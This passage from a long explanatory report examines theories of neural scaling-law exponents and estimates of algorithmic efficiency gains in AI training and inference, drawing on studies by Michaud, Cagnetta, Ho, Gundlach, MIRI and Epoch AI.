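| 10 | 5.8% | 1 in 160 | 16,000 |
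| 100 | 0.60% | 1 in 16,000 | 1.6 million |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 1 in 1.6 million | 160 million |

Each row requires 10 times the parameters and 100 times the data of the row above, and so 1,000 times the compute. Loss falls tenfold from one row to the next, which gives a compute exponent of one third. With a = 0.1, the same tenfold increase in skills would cut the loss by only 21 per cent.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that works this way. In each of its 500 subtasks, a network had to determine whether a particular set of three binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. The subtasks' frequencies followed Zipf's law. Networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, but these many small jumps added up to an average loss that fell smoothly as a power law.

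Michaud and colleagues looked for such skills in language by grouping 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted well, putting two tokens together if similar changes to the model's parameters would affect both predictions. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the 1.08 expected from the way total loss fell with model size. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory. But a parameter exponent of 0.348, as in the corrected Hoffmann equation, would predict 1.35, which is within the same margin. Because the test cannot distinguish a parameter exponent of 0.08 from one of 0.35, it provides little evidence about why the exponent is small.

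Two other findings count against this account. If the parameter exponent is a, the data exponent should be smaller, at a/(1+a). The corrected equation's parameter exponent of 0.348 implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.366. Sharma and Kaplan note that data exponents are slightly larger than parameter exponents in almost all published cases. Most individual tokens also don't show the expected jump, and their loss usually improves at several model sizes instead. Michaud and colleagues suggest that such tokens draw on many skills, but concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation.

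### An exponent from the statistics of text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculate the data exponent from two properties of the text. Knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict, but each additional token helps less. And the statistical link between two tokens weakens as the distance between them grows, so it takes more data to distinguish a distant link from chance. The calculation runs as follows:

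1. The link between tokens n places apart weakens as n^(−b). In a sample of D tokens, chance produces apparent links of a size proportional to D^(−1/2).
2. A model can therefore learn to use links up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2b)).
3. The loss of a perfect predictor that sees only the last n tokens approaches its minimum as n^(−g).
4. Combining these gives a data exponent of g/(2b).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured g = 0.325 and b = 0.88 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by AI models, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. At these values, doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much data and removes only 20 per cent of the reducible loss. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. They then trained models on different amounts of each text, and the measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the margin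 of error over most of the range.

This is the most precise test of any of these theories, because nobody adjusted the prediction to fit the learning curve. But it is not fully independent of neural networks, since the team estimated g from the losses of trained models. Models of several types gave consistent values, which suggests that g is a property of the text. The experiments also involved usable contexts of only a few tens of tokens, while developers now train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more. The theory covers only the effect of adding data, and only for models that quickly learn to exploit all the usable context.

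If the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues holds at larger scales, a broad class of deep networks would share the same exponent on a given text and differ only by a constant factor. They do not rule out a class of methods with a larger exponent, and their theory does not explain the two statistics it relies on. Debowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derives scaling laws from word frequencies by way of vocabulary growth, but does not explain why the unpredictability of language follows a power law. Power-law scaling may not require power laws in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues found it in models trained on random walks through networks of points, even though the data had no explicit power-law structure.

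### Crowded representations

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) looks for the cause of diminishing returns inside the model. A language model represents each token with a fixed number of values, called the model's width. The width is typically a few thousand at most, but the vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens, and there are even more concepts to represent. Models therefore use superposition, which means storing more features than a layer has dimensions.

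One can picture each feature as an arrow in a space of m dimensions. Only m arrows can be exactly perpendicular, and so not interfere with each other. Far more can be nearly perpendicular, but they overlap slightly. When there are many more arrows than dimensions, the typical overlap is at best about 1/√m. The resulting error grows with the square of the overlap, so it is proportional to 1/m, and doubling the width m halves it.

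The team tested this on a small network that had to compress lists of features and reconstruct them. When training made the network store only the most common features, without overlap, loss equalled the total frequency of the features left out, much as in the skill-frequency account. Loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did. When the network stored all the features with overlap, loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions.

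Real language models resemble the second case. In four families of openly available models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the overlaps fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell with an exponent of 0.91. Liu and colleagues inferred an exponent of 0.88 for the models in Hoffmann's study.

With an exponent close to 1, doubling a model's width roughly halves the part of the loss that depends on model size, but it requires much more than twice the compute. In Hoffmann's models, the number of parameters grew with the width to the power of 2.52, so doubling the width took 5.7 times the parameters. If training data grow in the same proportion, compute grows about 33-fold.

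The theory does not predict the 2.52 figure, which reflects how developers chose to combine width with depth (the number of layers). It also does not cover training data or the errors that arise as layers process what they have stored. Liu and colleagues assume, but do not derive, that these processing errors shrink at a similar rate. They expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added layers, so the near-1 exponent may not hold for the largest models.

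### Choosing the training data

The theories differ on what a developer could do to improve the exponent. In the superposition account, the error from overlap hardly depends on how common each feature is, so a different mix of data would not help much with that part of the loss. In the geometric and skill-frequency accounts, the data determine the exponent. Experiments show at least that the exponent can vary with the data. Bahri and colleagues found that adding noise to images changed it substantially, while merging the image categories into broader ones did not.

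In the skill-frequency example, learning 1,000 skills took 160 million randomly drawn examples because the rarest skill appeared only once in 1.6 million. If someone could pick exactly 100 examples of each skill, 100,000 would be enough. Learning ten times as many skills would then take 10 times the data instead of 100 times, and the compute exponent would rise from one third to one half. The compute-equivalent gain from such a method would also grow with scale, becoming 10 times larger in a run 100 times larger.

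Sorscher and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, show that if a developer can rank training examples well enough to know which to discard, error can in theory fall exponentially with the size of the remaining dataset. Each halving of the error would then require adding a fixed number of examples, whereas under a power law it requires multiplying the dataset by a fixed factor. In experiments with image classifiers on three standard datasets, including ImageNet, error fell faster than a power law.

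These curves count only the examples that remain after pruning, so they leave out the work of collecting and ranking the discarded ones. The method also depends on the quality of the ranking. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which score each example and keep the best ones generally fail when they keep about 30 per cent of the data or less, because accuracy drops sharply. Since the largest theoretical benefits come from discarding most of the data, the paper concludes that such methods cannot beat the power law. The image experiments show that a better exponent is possible over some range, but not that developers can keep it as datasets grow or obtain it for language models.

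### From predicting text to answering questions

These theories all explain errors on the task a model was trained for. Benchmarks usually test something else, so connecting the two requires a further assumption. For image classifiers, Sharma and Kaplan found that the share of misclassified CIFAR-10 pictures fell with almost the same exponent as the loss. The connection between loss and benchmark results is looser for language models, because a skill such as arithmetic can matter far more to a benchmark than to the average loss.

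Michaud and colleagues partly explain why performance rises suddenly on some tasks and gradually on others. The rise should be sudden if a task relies on one skill, or on several of similar frequency, and gradual if the skills have very different frequencies. For example, suppose skills are ranked by frequency and a benchmark has equally many questions on skills 1 to 10, 11 to 100, and 101 to 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of skills learned would then add the same number of correct answers, even though it would reduce loss by only a tenth as much as the previous one. Scores on a benchmark that tests only skills 101 to 200 would stay flat at first, then rise rapidly, then level off.

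The steady gain in the first of these benchmarks resembles the logarithmic rule of the invented capability index. That gain depends entirely on how the questions are spread over common and rare skills, and the theory gives no reason to expect benchmark designers to spread them evenly. The theory also treats skills as independent, but many real tasks require several at once, and some skills build on others. Liu and colleagues suggest that two models with the same loss could differ in their ability to reason, so loss may not fully determine capability. Reinforcement learning is even harder to fit into these theories, because the training data change as the model improves, while the geometric argument assumes a fixed surface to fill in.

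## Historical records of falling compute needs

Scaling experiments keep the method fixed and vary the compute. To measure how fast methods have improved, researchers instead pick a level of performance, usually a loss or a benchmark score, and look up how much compute developers needed to reach it in different years. These records cover a decade of real progress, but researchers are limited to the models that other people trained.

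### Image classifiers from 2012 to 2019

For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown took AlexNet as their reference, the image classifier with the best ImageNet results in 2012. For 79.1 per cent of the pictures, the correct label was among AlexNet's five best guesses. Relying mainly on public re-implementations of later networks, they worked out how much training each needed to match that accuracy. Converted to FLOP, the results in OpenAI's summary are as follows:

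| Network | Year | Training compute to match AlexNet (FLOP) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 6.1 × 10¹⁶ | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 21 times |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 6.0 × 10¹⁵ | 44 times |

Efficiency doubled about every 16 months, or grew 1.7-fold a year. Later networks needed fewer passes through the training images and fewer operations per pass. The total gain also depends on how long AlexNet's developers happened to train it. Hernandez and Brown calculated a 44-fold gain, but would have calculated a 30-fold gain if the developers had stopped after 62 passes.

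"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" found faster gains over shorter periods on tasks other than image classification: 61-fold in three years for translation, eightfold in one year for the board game Go, and fivefold in three months for the video game Dota 2. If the Dota 2 rate continued for a year, the gain would be 625-fold. Comparisons between two systems released close together easily produce such extreme rates.

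Hernandez and Brown warned that they had few data points on few tasks. They also did not count the initial creation of a capability, which they thought generally represented more conceptual progress than the later reductions in compute. The 44-fold gain therefore measures what Pilz and colleagues call the access effect.

### Effective data and effective parameters

Language models are harder to compare this way because few of them reach exactly the same loss. Ho and colleagues (2024) therefore fitted one equation to many models. They combined published results with 25 evaluations of their own, which gave them 231 usable models from 2012 to 2023. They measured each model's loss on standard text datasets, using three in total, two of them drawn from Wikipedia.

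They started from Hoffmann's scaling law and supposed that better methods make every parameter and every token count for more as time passes. With t as the number of years since a reference year, effective parameters and effective data are

N_eff = N × e^(nt) and D_eff = D × e^(dt)

where n and d are the yearly growth rates to be estimated. The augmented scaling law then reads

L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

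The preferred version has no irreducible loss, because the data were too noisy to estimate one. Adding it made little difference to the doubling time. The central estimates lead to the result in three steps:

1. For a model of fixed size, the parameter term fell by 0.4 per cent a year. Dividing 0.004 by the parameter exponent of 0.068 gives n = 0.06, so effective parameters grew by about 6 per cent a year.
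2. For a fixed amount of data, the data term fell by about 3.6 per cent a year. Dividing 0.036 by the data exponent of 0.040 gives d = 0.9, so effective data grew about 2.5-fold a year.
3. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two rates add up to 0.96. Effective compute therefore grew 2.6-fold a year, which means a doubling every 8.7 months.

Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on resampled data and found a median doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That equals 2.7-fold growth a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.4.

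The second step shows why efficiency figures are so large. Under the scaling laws, loss falls slowly as data grows, so without better methods it would take 2.5 times the data to lower one term of the loss by less than 4 per cent. Methods that achieve the same fall are therefore counted as a 2.5-fold gain. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of progress in methods lowers perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by about 10 per cent. For a model with a loss of 3, that is a fall in loss of about 0.1, or 3 to 4 per cent.

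The split between parameters and data is much less certain than the total. Neither rate differs reliably from zero on its own, and a high estimate of one goes with a low estimate of the other. The team also tested how well about 90 versions of the equation predicted models left out of the fit. The ten best versions together gave a doubling time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Versions in which the scaling exponents changed over time did almost as well as the preferred one, so the data don't show whether better methods help small and large runs equally, as the preferred equation assumes.

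Extended over 2014 to 2023, the estimates imply that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. But no comparison in the data shows an efficiency gain as large as 10,000-fold. Ho and colleagues also calculated how much each factor lowered perplexity, averaging over the orders in which the factors could be added. Larger models and datasets accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement, and better methods for 5 to 40 per cent. The largest advance in method was the transformer, which gave an improvement equivalent to using about 7 times as much compute (interval 3 to 46).

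### Compute and time rose together

Developers adopted better methods in the same years that they trained larger models, so the historical data contain few cases of one without the other. Suppose the best models gain 10.8 points a year on the invented capability index while their training compute grows fourfold. Unless we know how many points a tenfold increase in compute is worth, we can't tell how much of that gain came from better methods.

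| Points per tenfold compute | Yearly points from compute | Yearly points from efficiency | Implied efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 7.8 | 36 times |
| 10 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 3 times |
| 15 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 times |

All three rows fit the same history perfectly. The less a researcher assumes compute contributes, the larger the efficiency gain has to be. The required gain grows very quickly because a lower return on compute leaves more points for efficiency to explain and also makes each of those points equivalent to more compute. Distinguishing between the rows requires models that used the same methods but different amounts of compute.

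*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues, presents the capability scale that became the ECI. In the scale's original units, the best models improved by 0.55 a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To separate out the contribution of compute, the team used 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama, each of which came in several sizes. They estimated how much capability rises with compute within a generation, applied the same slope to all other models, and attributed the rest of the progress to efficiency.

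According to a later overview from Epoch AI, this gave a 6-fold gain per year, with intervals from 2 to 50 depending on the model family. A simpler regression gave 20-fold, and directly comparing models of similar capability gave 2 to 400, with a central value of 10. Most of the uncertainty in the main estimate comes from the slope, the unknown in the first column of the table above.

The economist Parker Whitfill separately objected that such fits assume all developers have equally good methods at any given date, although some are clearly ahead. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit will attribute to compute some of the gains that came from better methods. The error could go in either direction, and Ho concedes that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than one of his papers estimated. Whitfill and two co-authors estimated a rate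 of 3 times a year, with an interval of 2 to 40. Using updated data, Epoch AI has widened the interval of the 2024 estimate to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

### How fast others catch up

The highest recent estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. The analysis applies Hernandez and Brown's simple approach to language models from 2023 to 2025. It measures capability with the evaluation company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several levels on the index, it finds the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, and fits a line through these records. A weighted average of the slopes gives a 60-fold fall in compute a year, and the median gives 16-fold.

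Each line is based on two to eight models, and the slopes range from a twofold to a 30,000-fold fall in compute per year. The steepest line starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with, by outside estimates, far less compute. The line is so steep because xAI had used a lot of compute, not because methods improved that much in a week.

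One critic argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both reputed to have been trained inefficiently, accounted for the whole result. A rerun without these two models lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic also argued that a method with such scattered results is unreliable, which is harder to answer. Still, the two sides expected a similar pace. MIRI's overall guess for catch-up progress was 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200, and the critic forecast roughly a 13-fold fall on the same measure over the following year.

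Higher inference compute offsets some of the saving in training compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model cost more to use, because it wrote many more tokens before answering and each token cost about the same. Benchmark questions are also more likely to have appeared in newer models' training data, which makes the progress look faster than it was.

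### Epoch AI's best guess

In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho draws on these studies to estimate an efficiency gain of about 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. The estimate is meant to cover all of training, including the post-training stages that follow the initial training on text. It is a judgement that Ho says might change from day to day. One of his supporting cases is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU. That comparison implies a gain of only 2 to 5 times a year.

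Ho finds a tenfold annual rate hard to explain. Almost six years separate GPT-2 from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, so that rate would mean a millionfold gain between two models of fairly similar design. He points to better training data and a few improvements whose benefit grows with the size of the training run as possible explanations. Distillation shows how data can produce very large apparent gains. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

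A comparison of actual costs points to slower progress. The researcher Andrej Karpathy built nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs about $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from 2026, attributes this 600-fold fall to cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better data (8), better learning algorithms (5) and better use of the chips (2.5). Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. The split is guesswork by a writer who disclaims expertise in training language models, but the total comes from reported costs. The comparison covers only a very modest level of capability, and gains could be larger for more capable models.

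The estimates differ partly because they measure different things:

| Estimate | What stays fixed | What falls | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | Accuracy on ImageNet | Compute for the final training run | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Loss on three text collections | Compute for initial training on text | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.4) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Score on a combined capability scale | Training compute, without distilled models | 6 (2 to 50) |
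| MIRI, 2023–2025 | Level on an average of ten benchmarks | Training compute of the most economical model, distilled or not | 16 to 60 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Capability in general | All training compute, by judgement | 10 (2 to 50) |

MIRI limits its claim to how quickly other developers can reproduce an existing capability. Its figure includes gains from distillation, so it is a poor guide to how much better methods will improve a leading developer's next model. The two statistical fits are better guides, but only if their estimated gains also hold for training runs larger than any in the data.

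### Cheaper answers and more expensive records

Running a trained model has become more efficient too. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied each model's token count by the lowest listed price per token. Their main comparison leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score.

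| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the price of a fixed score | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 |

For the software benchmark, the interval does not rule out a rise in prices. Cheaper hardware and stronger competition explain some of the fall on the other two. To remove these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which leave providers little room for profit because any company can download and run them. They then divided by the improvement in hardware, which left a gain of about 3× per year. This result depends on considering only the most economical models. Across all open-weight models in the data, the science benchmark shows no clear gain after the hardware adjustment.

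Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This is compatible with the falling cost of reaching a fixed score, because the record score keeps rising. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next small improvement takes a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did.

Taking moderate values from both ranges, suppose the price of a fixed score falls tenfold in a year and the cost of the record score triples. At the previous year's prices, the new record would have cost 30 times as much as the old one. Developers have put the whole efficiency gain, plus more money, into higher scores. In this case efficiency gains do raise capability, but a large gain in efficiency produces a modest gain in capability.

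Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores would have risen at constant cost. Among the most economical models, the odds of a correct answer on the science benchmark grew 3.7-fold a year, but only about twofold once the team adjusted for the cost of running the benchmark. A model that starts at 50 per cent would reach 79 per cent after a year at the first rate and 66 per cent at the second. In mathematics, about 85 per cent of the yearly progress, measured in log odds, remained after the same adjustment. These figures are uncertain because the cost of running models rose over time, as training compute did, so the effect of higher spending is again hard to separate from that of other improvements over the same period. Among just the seven models that had set records on the science benchmark, adjusting for cost made no difference.

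*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that distillation from ever better large models explains most of the threefold gain in inference. If so, prices fall mainly because frontier models improve, and would fall more slowly if that improvement stopped. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell fastest at high scores, by about 31-fold a year for the top group on the science benchmark and 1.7-fold for the bottom group. They mention distillation as a possible reason.

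*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index for all the models on sale, whereas the price of a fixed score covers only the cheapest way to reach one level of performance. The index adjusts for quality as statistical offices do for computer prices. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59 per cent. The average list price rose slightly, so the entire decline came from new models that offered more capability for similar money. Half of the decline occurred in two months, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the index. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

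Zhu's index also shows how much such rates depend on the capability scale. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models in the index showed signs that their questions had been in training data. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but it did change the gaps between their scores. With one way of handling measurement error, it reduced the estimated yearly fall in price from 59 to 32 per cent.

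Users ultimately pay for completed tasks, so a cheaper token saves them nothing if a model needs many more tokens per task. Zhu withdrew a result about the price per task that appeared in the first version of the paper. The new estimates are all compatible with either a rise or a fall, mainly because Zhu had only one measurement of token counts, from summer 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, too few to confirm or contradict it.

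## Ablation experiments on efficiency gains

The historical records provide estimates only of the combined effect of all improvements in method. Ablation experiments, in which researchers train the same model with and without a particular method and compare the results, can show what each method contributed and whether it would have helped a model of a different size. The experiments in this section measure loss.

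In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used ablations to look for the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had inferred from published models. The figures below come from the paper's revised version unless otherwise stated.

### One method at a time

The team started with a small modern transformer of about 3.6 million parameters. Training a model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter takes roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, on the order of ten billion times less than GPT-4 took. They then swapped individual components for older or alternative versions:

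- the activation function, a formula that each unit of the network applies to its input
- the positional encoding, which gives the model information about the order of the tokens
- normalisation, which keeps the values inside the network within a stable range
- the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the parameter adjustments are at each stage of training
- the optimiser, the rule that turns prediction errors into parameter adjustments

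The team recorded how much compute each version of the model needed to reach a fixed loss on text outside the training data. The compute-equivalent gain between two versions was the ratio of those amounts.

Most gains were small. Normalising values before each layer's main calculation instead of after it gave a 1.87-fold efficiency gain, and a simpler normalisation formula added 9 per cent. AdamW, a widely used optimiser, was 1.67 times as efficient as an older one called SGD. Changing the learning-rate schedule affected efficiency by less than 5 per cent.

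The team also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the main type of language model before the transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of what it has read, while a transformer processes all the tokens of a passage in parallel. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTM to transformer, gave a gain of 7.9.

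Some methods were too difficult to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies. They estimated a gain of about 2x from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Better ways of splitting text into tokens might give another 1.68x, and better data up to 3x. Even if all these gains multiplied, the total would be under 100x, far short of 22,000x.

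### A shift or a change of slope

The missing gains could come from methods that help large models more than small ones. Some methods save the same fraction of compute in every run. On a log-log plot of reducible loss against compute, they shift the line sideways without changing its slope, which is the scaling exponent. Other methods make the line steeper, so their compute-equivalent gain grows with the size of the run.

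Suppose an old method has a scaling exponent of 0.067 and reaches a reducible loss of 3.00 with 10¹⁷ FLOP. Two new methods each give a tenfold efficiency gain at that compute budget, but the second also raises the exponent to 0.093.

| | Run of 10¹⁷ FLOP | Run of 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss, old method | 3.00 | 1.62 |
| Reducible loss, shifted line | 2.57 | 1.39 |
| Reducible loss, steeper line | 2.57 | 1.09 |
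| Gain from the shift | 10 times | 10 times |
| Gain from the steeper line | 10 times | about 360 times |

A researcher who tested the two new methods only in the smaller run could not tell them apart. With the second method, every tenfold increase in the size of the run multiplies the gain by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4.

A steeper slope also helps a large developer more than a small one. On the invented capability index, the large developer has 100 times the compute and leads by 20 points, and a shift that gives both developers a tenfold gain leaves that lead unchanged. If a steeper line gives the small developer a tenfold gain, worth 10 points, the large one gets about a 60-fold gain, worth 18 points, and its lead grows to 28.

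### From LSTM to transformer

The two exponents in this example are the ones Gundlach and colleagues measured for LSTMs and modern transformers. They trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

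With these exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times the compute for an LSTM and 1,700 times for a transformer. Ord's argument that better methods leave the exponent unchanged therefore fails for the switch from LSTMs to transformers. It fits later improvements better. When the team reversed four of the changes made to transformers since 2017, the exponent hardly changed, and changing the optimiser also had little effect on it.

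The other scale-dependent improvement was Hoffmann's correction to how Kaplan's team divided compute between model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain without training any models. They assumed that Hoffmann's original equation was right, used it to calculate the loss from Kaplan's division, and then calculated how much compute a run with the best division would need to reach the same loss. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and 18× at 10²⁴. The gain grows because Kaplan's recommendation gets further from the best division as runs get larger. The historical benefit is uncertain because nobody knows which recommendation the developers of many models followed.

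The team then extended these results to the size of notable training runs in later years. The first version of the paper also covered 2025, when it put that size at 2 × 10²³ FLOP:

| Source of gain | 2023, revised version | 2023, first version | 2025, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 725 | 846 |
| Better division between model size and data | 3.7 | 3.7 | nearly 10 |
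| Mixture-of-experts and other changes | about 2.6 | 2.6 | about 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 | 6,930 | 21,400 |

In the revised version, the first two rows account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale, or about 10 of its 12 doublings. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho's 22,000-fold gain. Better data and tokenisation could fill most of the gap if they produced the fivefold gain that other studies suggest. But closing the gap would prove little because Ho's figure is so uncertain. His interval of 1.8- to 6.4-fold growth a year compounds over ten years to a range from about 360-fold to more than 100 million-fold.

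The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. The largest transformer runs used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 65,000 times less than the 2023 figure. Over that range, the measured exponents imply that the transformer's advantage grows about 74-fold. If the LSTM's true exponent were 0.072 instead of 0.067, the advantage would grow only 25-fold. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the LSTMs might change the comparison, since researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs. The revised version of the paper, which included a larger LSTM, halved the estimated efficiency gain from switching to transformers.

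The smallest models are also unusual. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so embeddings make up almost all of the smallest transformer's 1.6 million parameters, compared with less than half of the largest one's. Still, the transformer's exponent is close to those another team found with the same tokeniser.

Published results from 2017 give the extrapolation some support. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues compared the training compute of translation systems. A transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP did at least as well as an earlier system that used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, an efficiency gain of about 23 times. A second comparison gave a gain of just over 50 times. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain of 77 times at 2017 compute levels, which is somewhat higher but of the same order of magnitude.

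### Why separate gains do not multiply

If one method doubles efficiency and another triples it, using both gives a sixfold gain only if neither changes the other's effect. Two methods that both make training more stable, for example, may partly solve the same problem, so the second adds less than it would alone.

Sanderson and colleagues tested combinations with nanoGPT, a small public version of GPT-2. They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. They calculated the compute-equivalent gain by dividing the number of steps the basic model took to reach its final loss by the number the changed model took to reach the same loss. If the changed model never reached that loss, they used the changed model's best loss as the target.

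| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary positional encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Product of these three gains | 3.65 | 1.92 |
| All three used together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Combining the three methods gave a slightly smaller gain than the product of their separate gains, so the results don't support Sanderson and colleagues' suggestion that the methods may reinforce one another.

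Gundlach and colleagues found a much larger shortfall. Multiplying the separate gains from changes made since the first transformers gives 3.55-fold, but the combined gain was only 1.33-fold. With the switch from LSTM to transformer included, the product was 21.7-fold and the combined gain 7.9-fold. The size of the shortfall depends on how the combined gain is measured. These figures come from fitted scaling laws, while individual training runs give 2.7-fold for the changes to transformers, which is much closer to 3.55, and 5.9-fold for all the changes. The combined gain was smaller than the product in every case, so multiplying the gains that separate papers report will probably overstate total progress. Ten improvements of 1.5-fold each would give a 58-fold gain if they multiplied fully, but only about 8-fold if half of each gain, on a logarithmic scale, overlapped with the others.

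The nanoGPT results are weaker evidence about the effect of scale. Sanderson and colleagues call the first three methods compute-independent, meaning they help at any size, and the two attention methods compute-dependent. The attention methods, which simplify how the model relates tokens to one another, did help more in the larger model. But the combined benefit of the supposedly compute-independent methods fell from 3.48 to 1.80. The figures for the larger model also conflict. Both attention methods reached a lower loss than the basic model, so by the paper's definition their gains should be at least 1. Two model sizes, only about a factor of two apart, are too few to establish a trend.

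Counting operations doesn't capture the gain from FlashAttention, which reorganises how chips move data and leaves the number of operations almost unchanged. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes.

### Data, experts and post-training

Neither team ran ablations on training data, which may matter more than most of the methods they tested. The essay *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that varied both the model design, from GPT-2 to the newer OLMo-2, and the dataset, from a 2019 collection of web pages to much larger and better filtered datasets from 2025. Under what the essay calls a naive interpretation, better data accounted for most of the progress between 2019 and 2024. The benefit of better data may also depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which filtering helped small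 runs but became less useful as compute grew, until using all the data was best.

Gundlach's fixed twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models may be too low. Forethought cites two studies with higher estimates, one of sevenfold for runs of 10²² FLOP and the other of twentyfold for runs of 10²⁰ FLOP. The studies disagree widely about the size of the gain, but both found that it grew with compute. If they are right about that, scale-dependent methods account for even more of past progress. Gundlach's research group, MIT FutureTech, published a post about the paper called *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and a commenter there also argued that the gain could be underestimated. This happens when studies compare mixture-of-experts and dense models at equal compute without giving each the balance of model size and data that suits it.

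The experiments also leave out post-training, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Forethought thinks it rather likely that these methods also work better at larger scale. For instance, reinforcement learning can only reward successes if the model sometimes succeeds. But Forethought found no conclusive measurements, and nobody has a curve for post-training like the one for LSTMs and transformers.

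### Research with a fixed amount of compute

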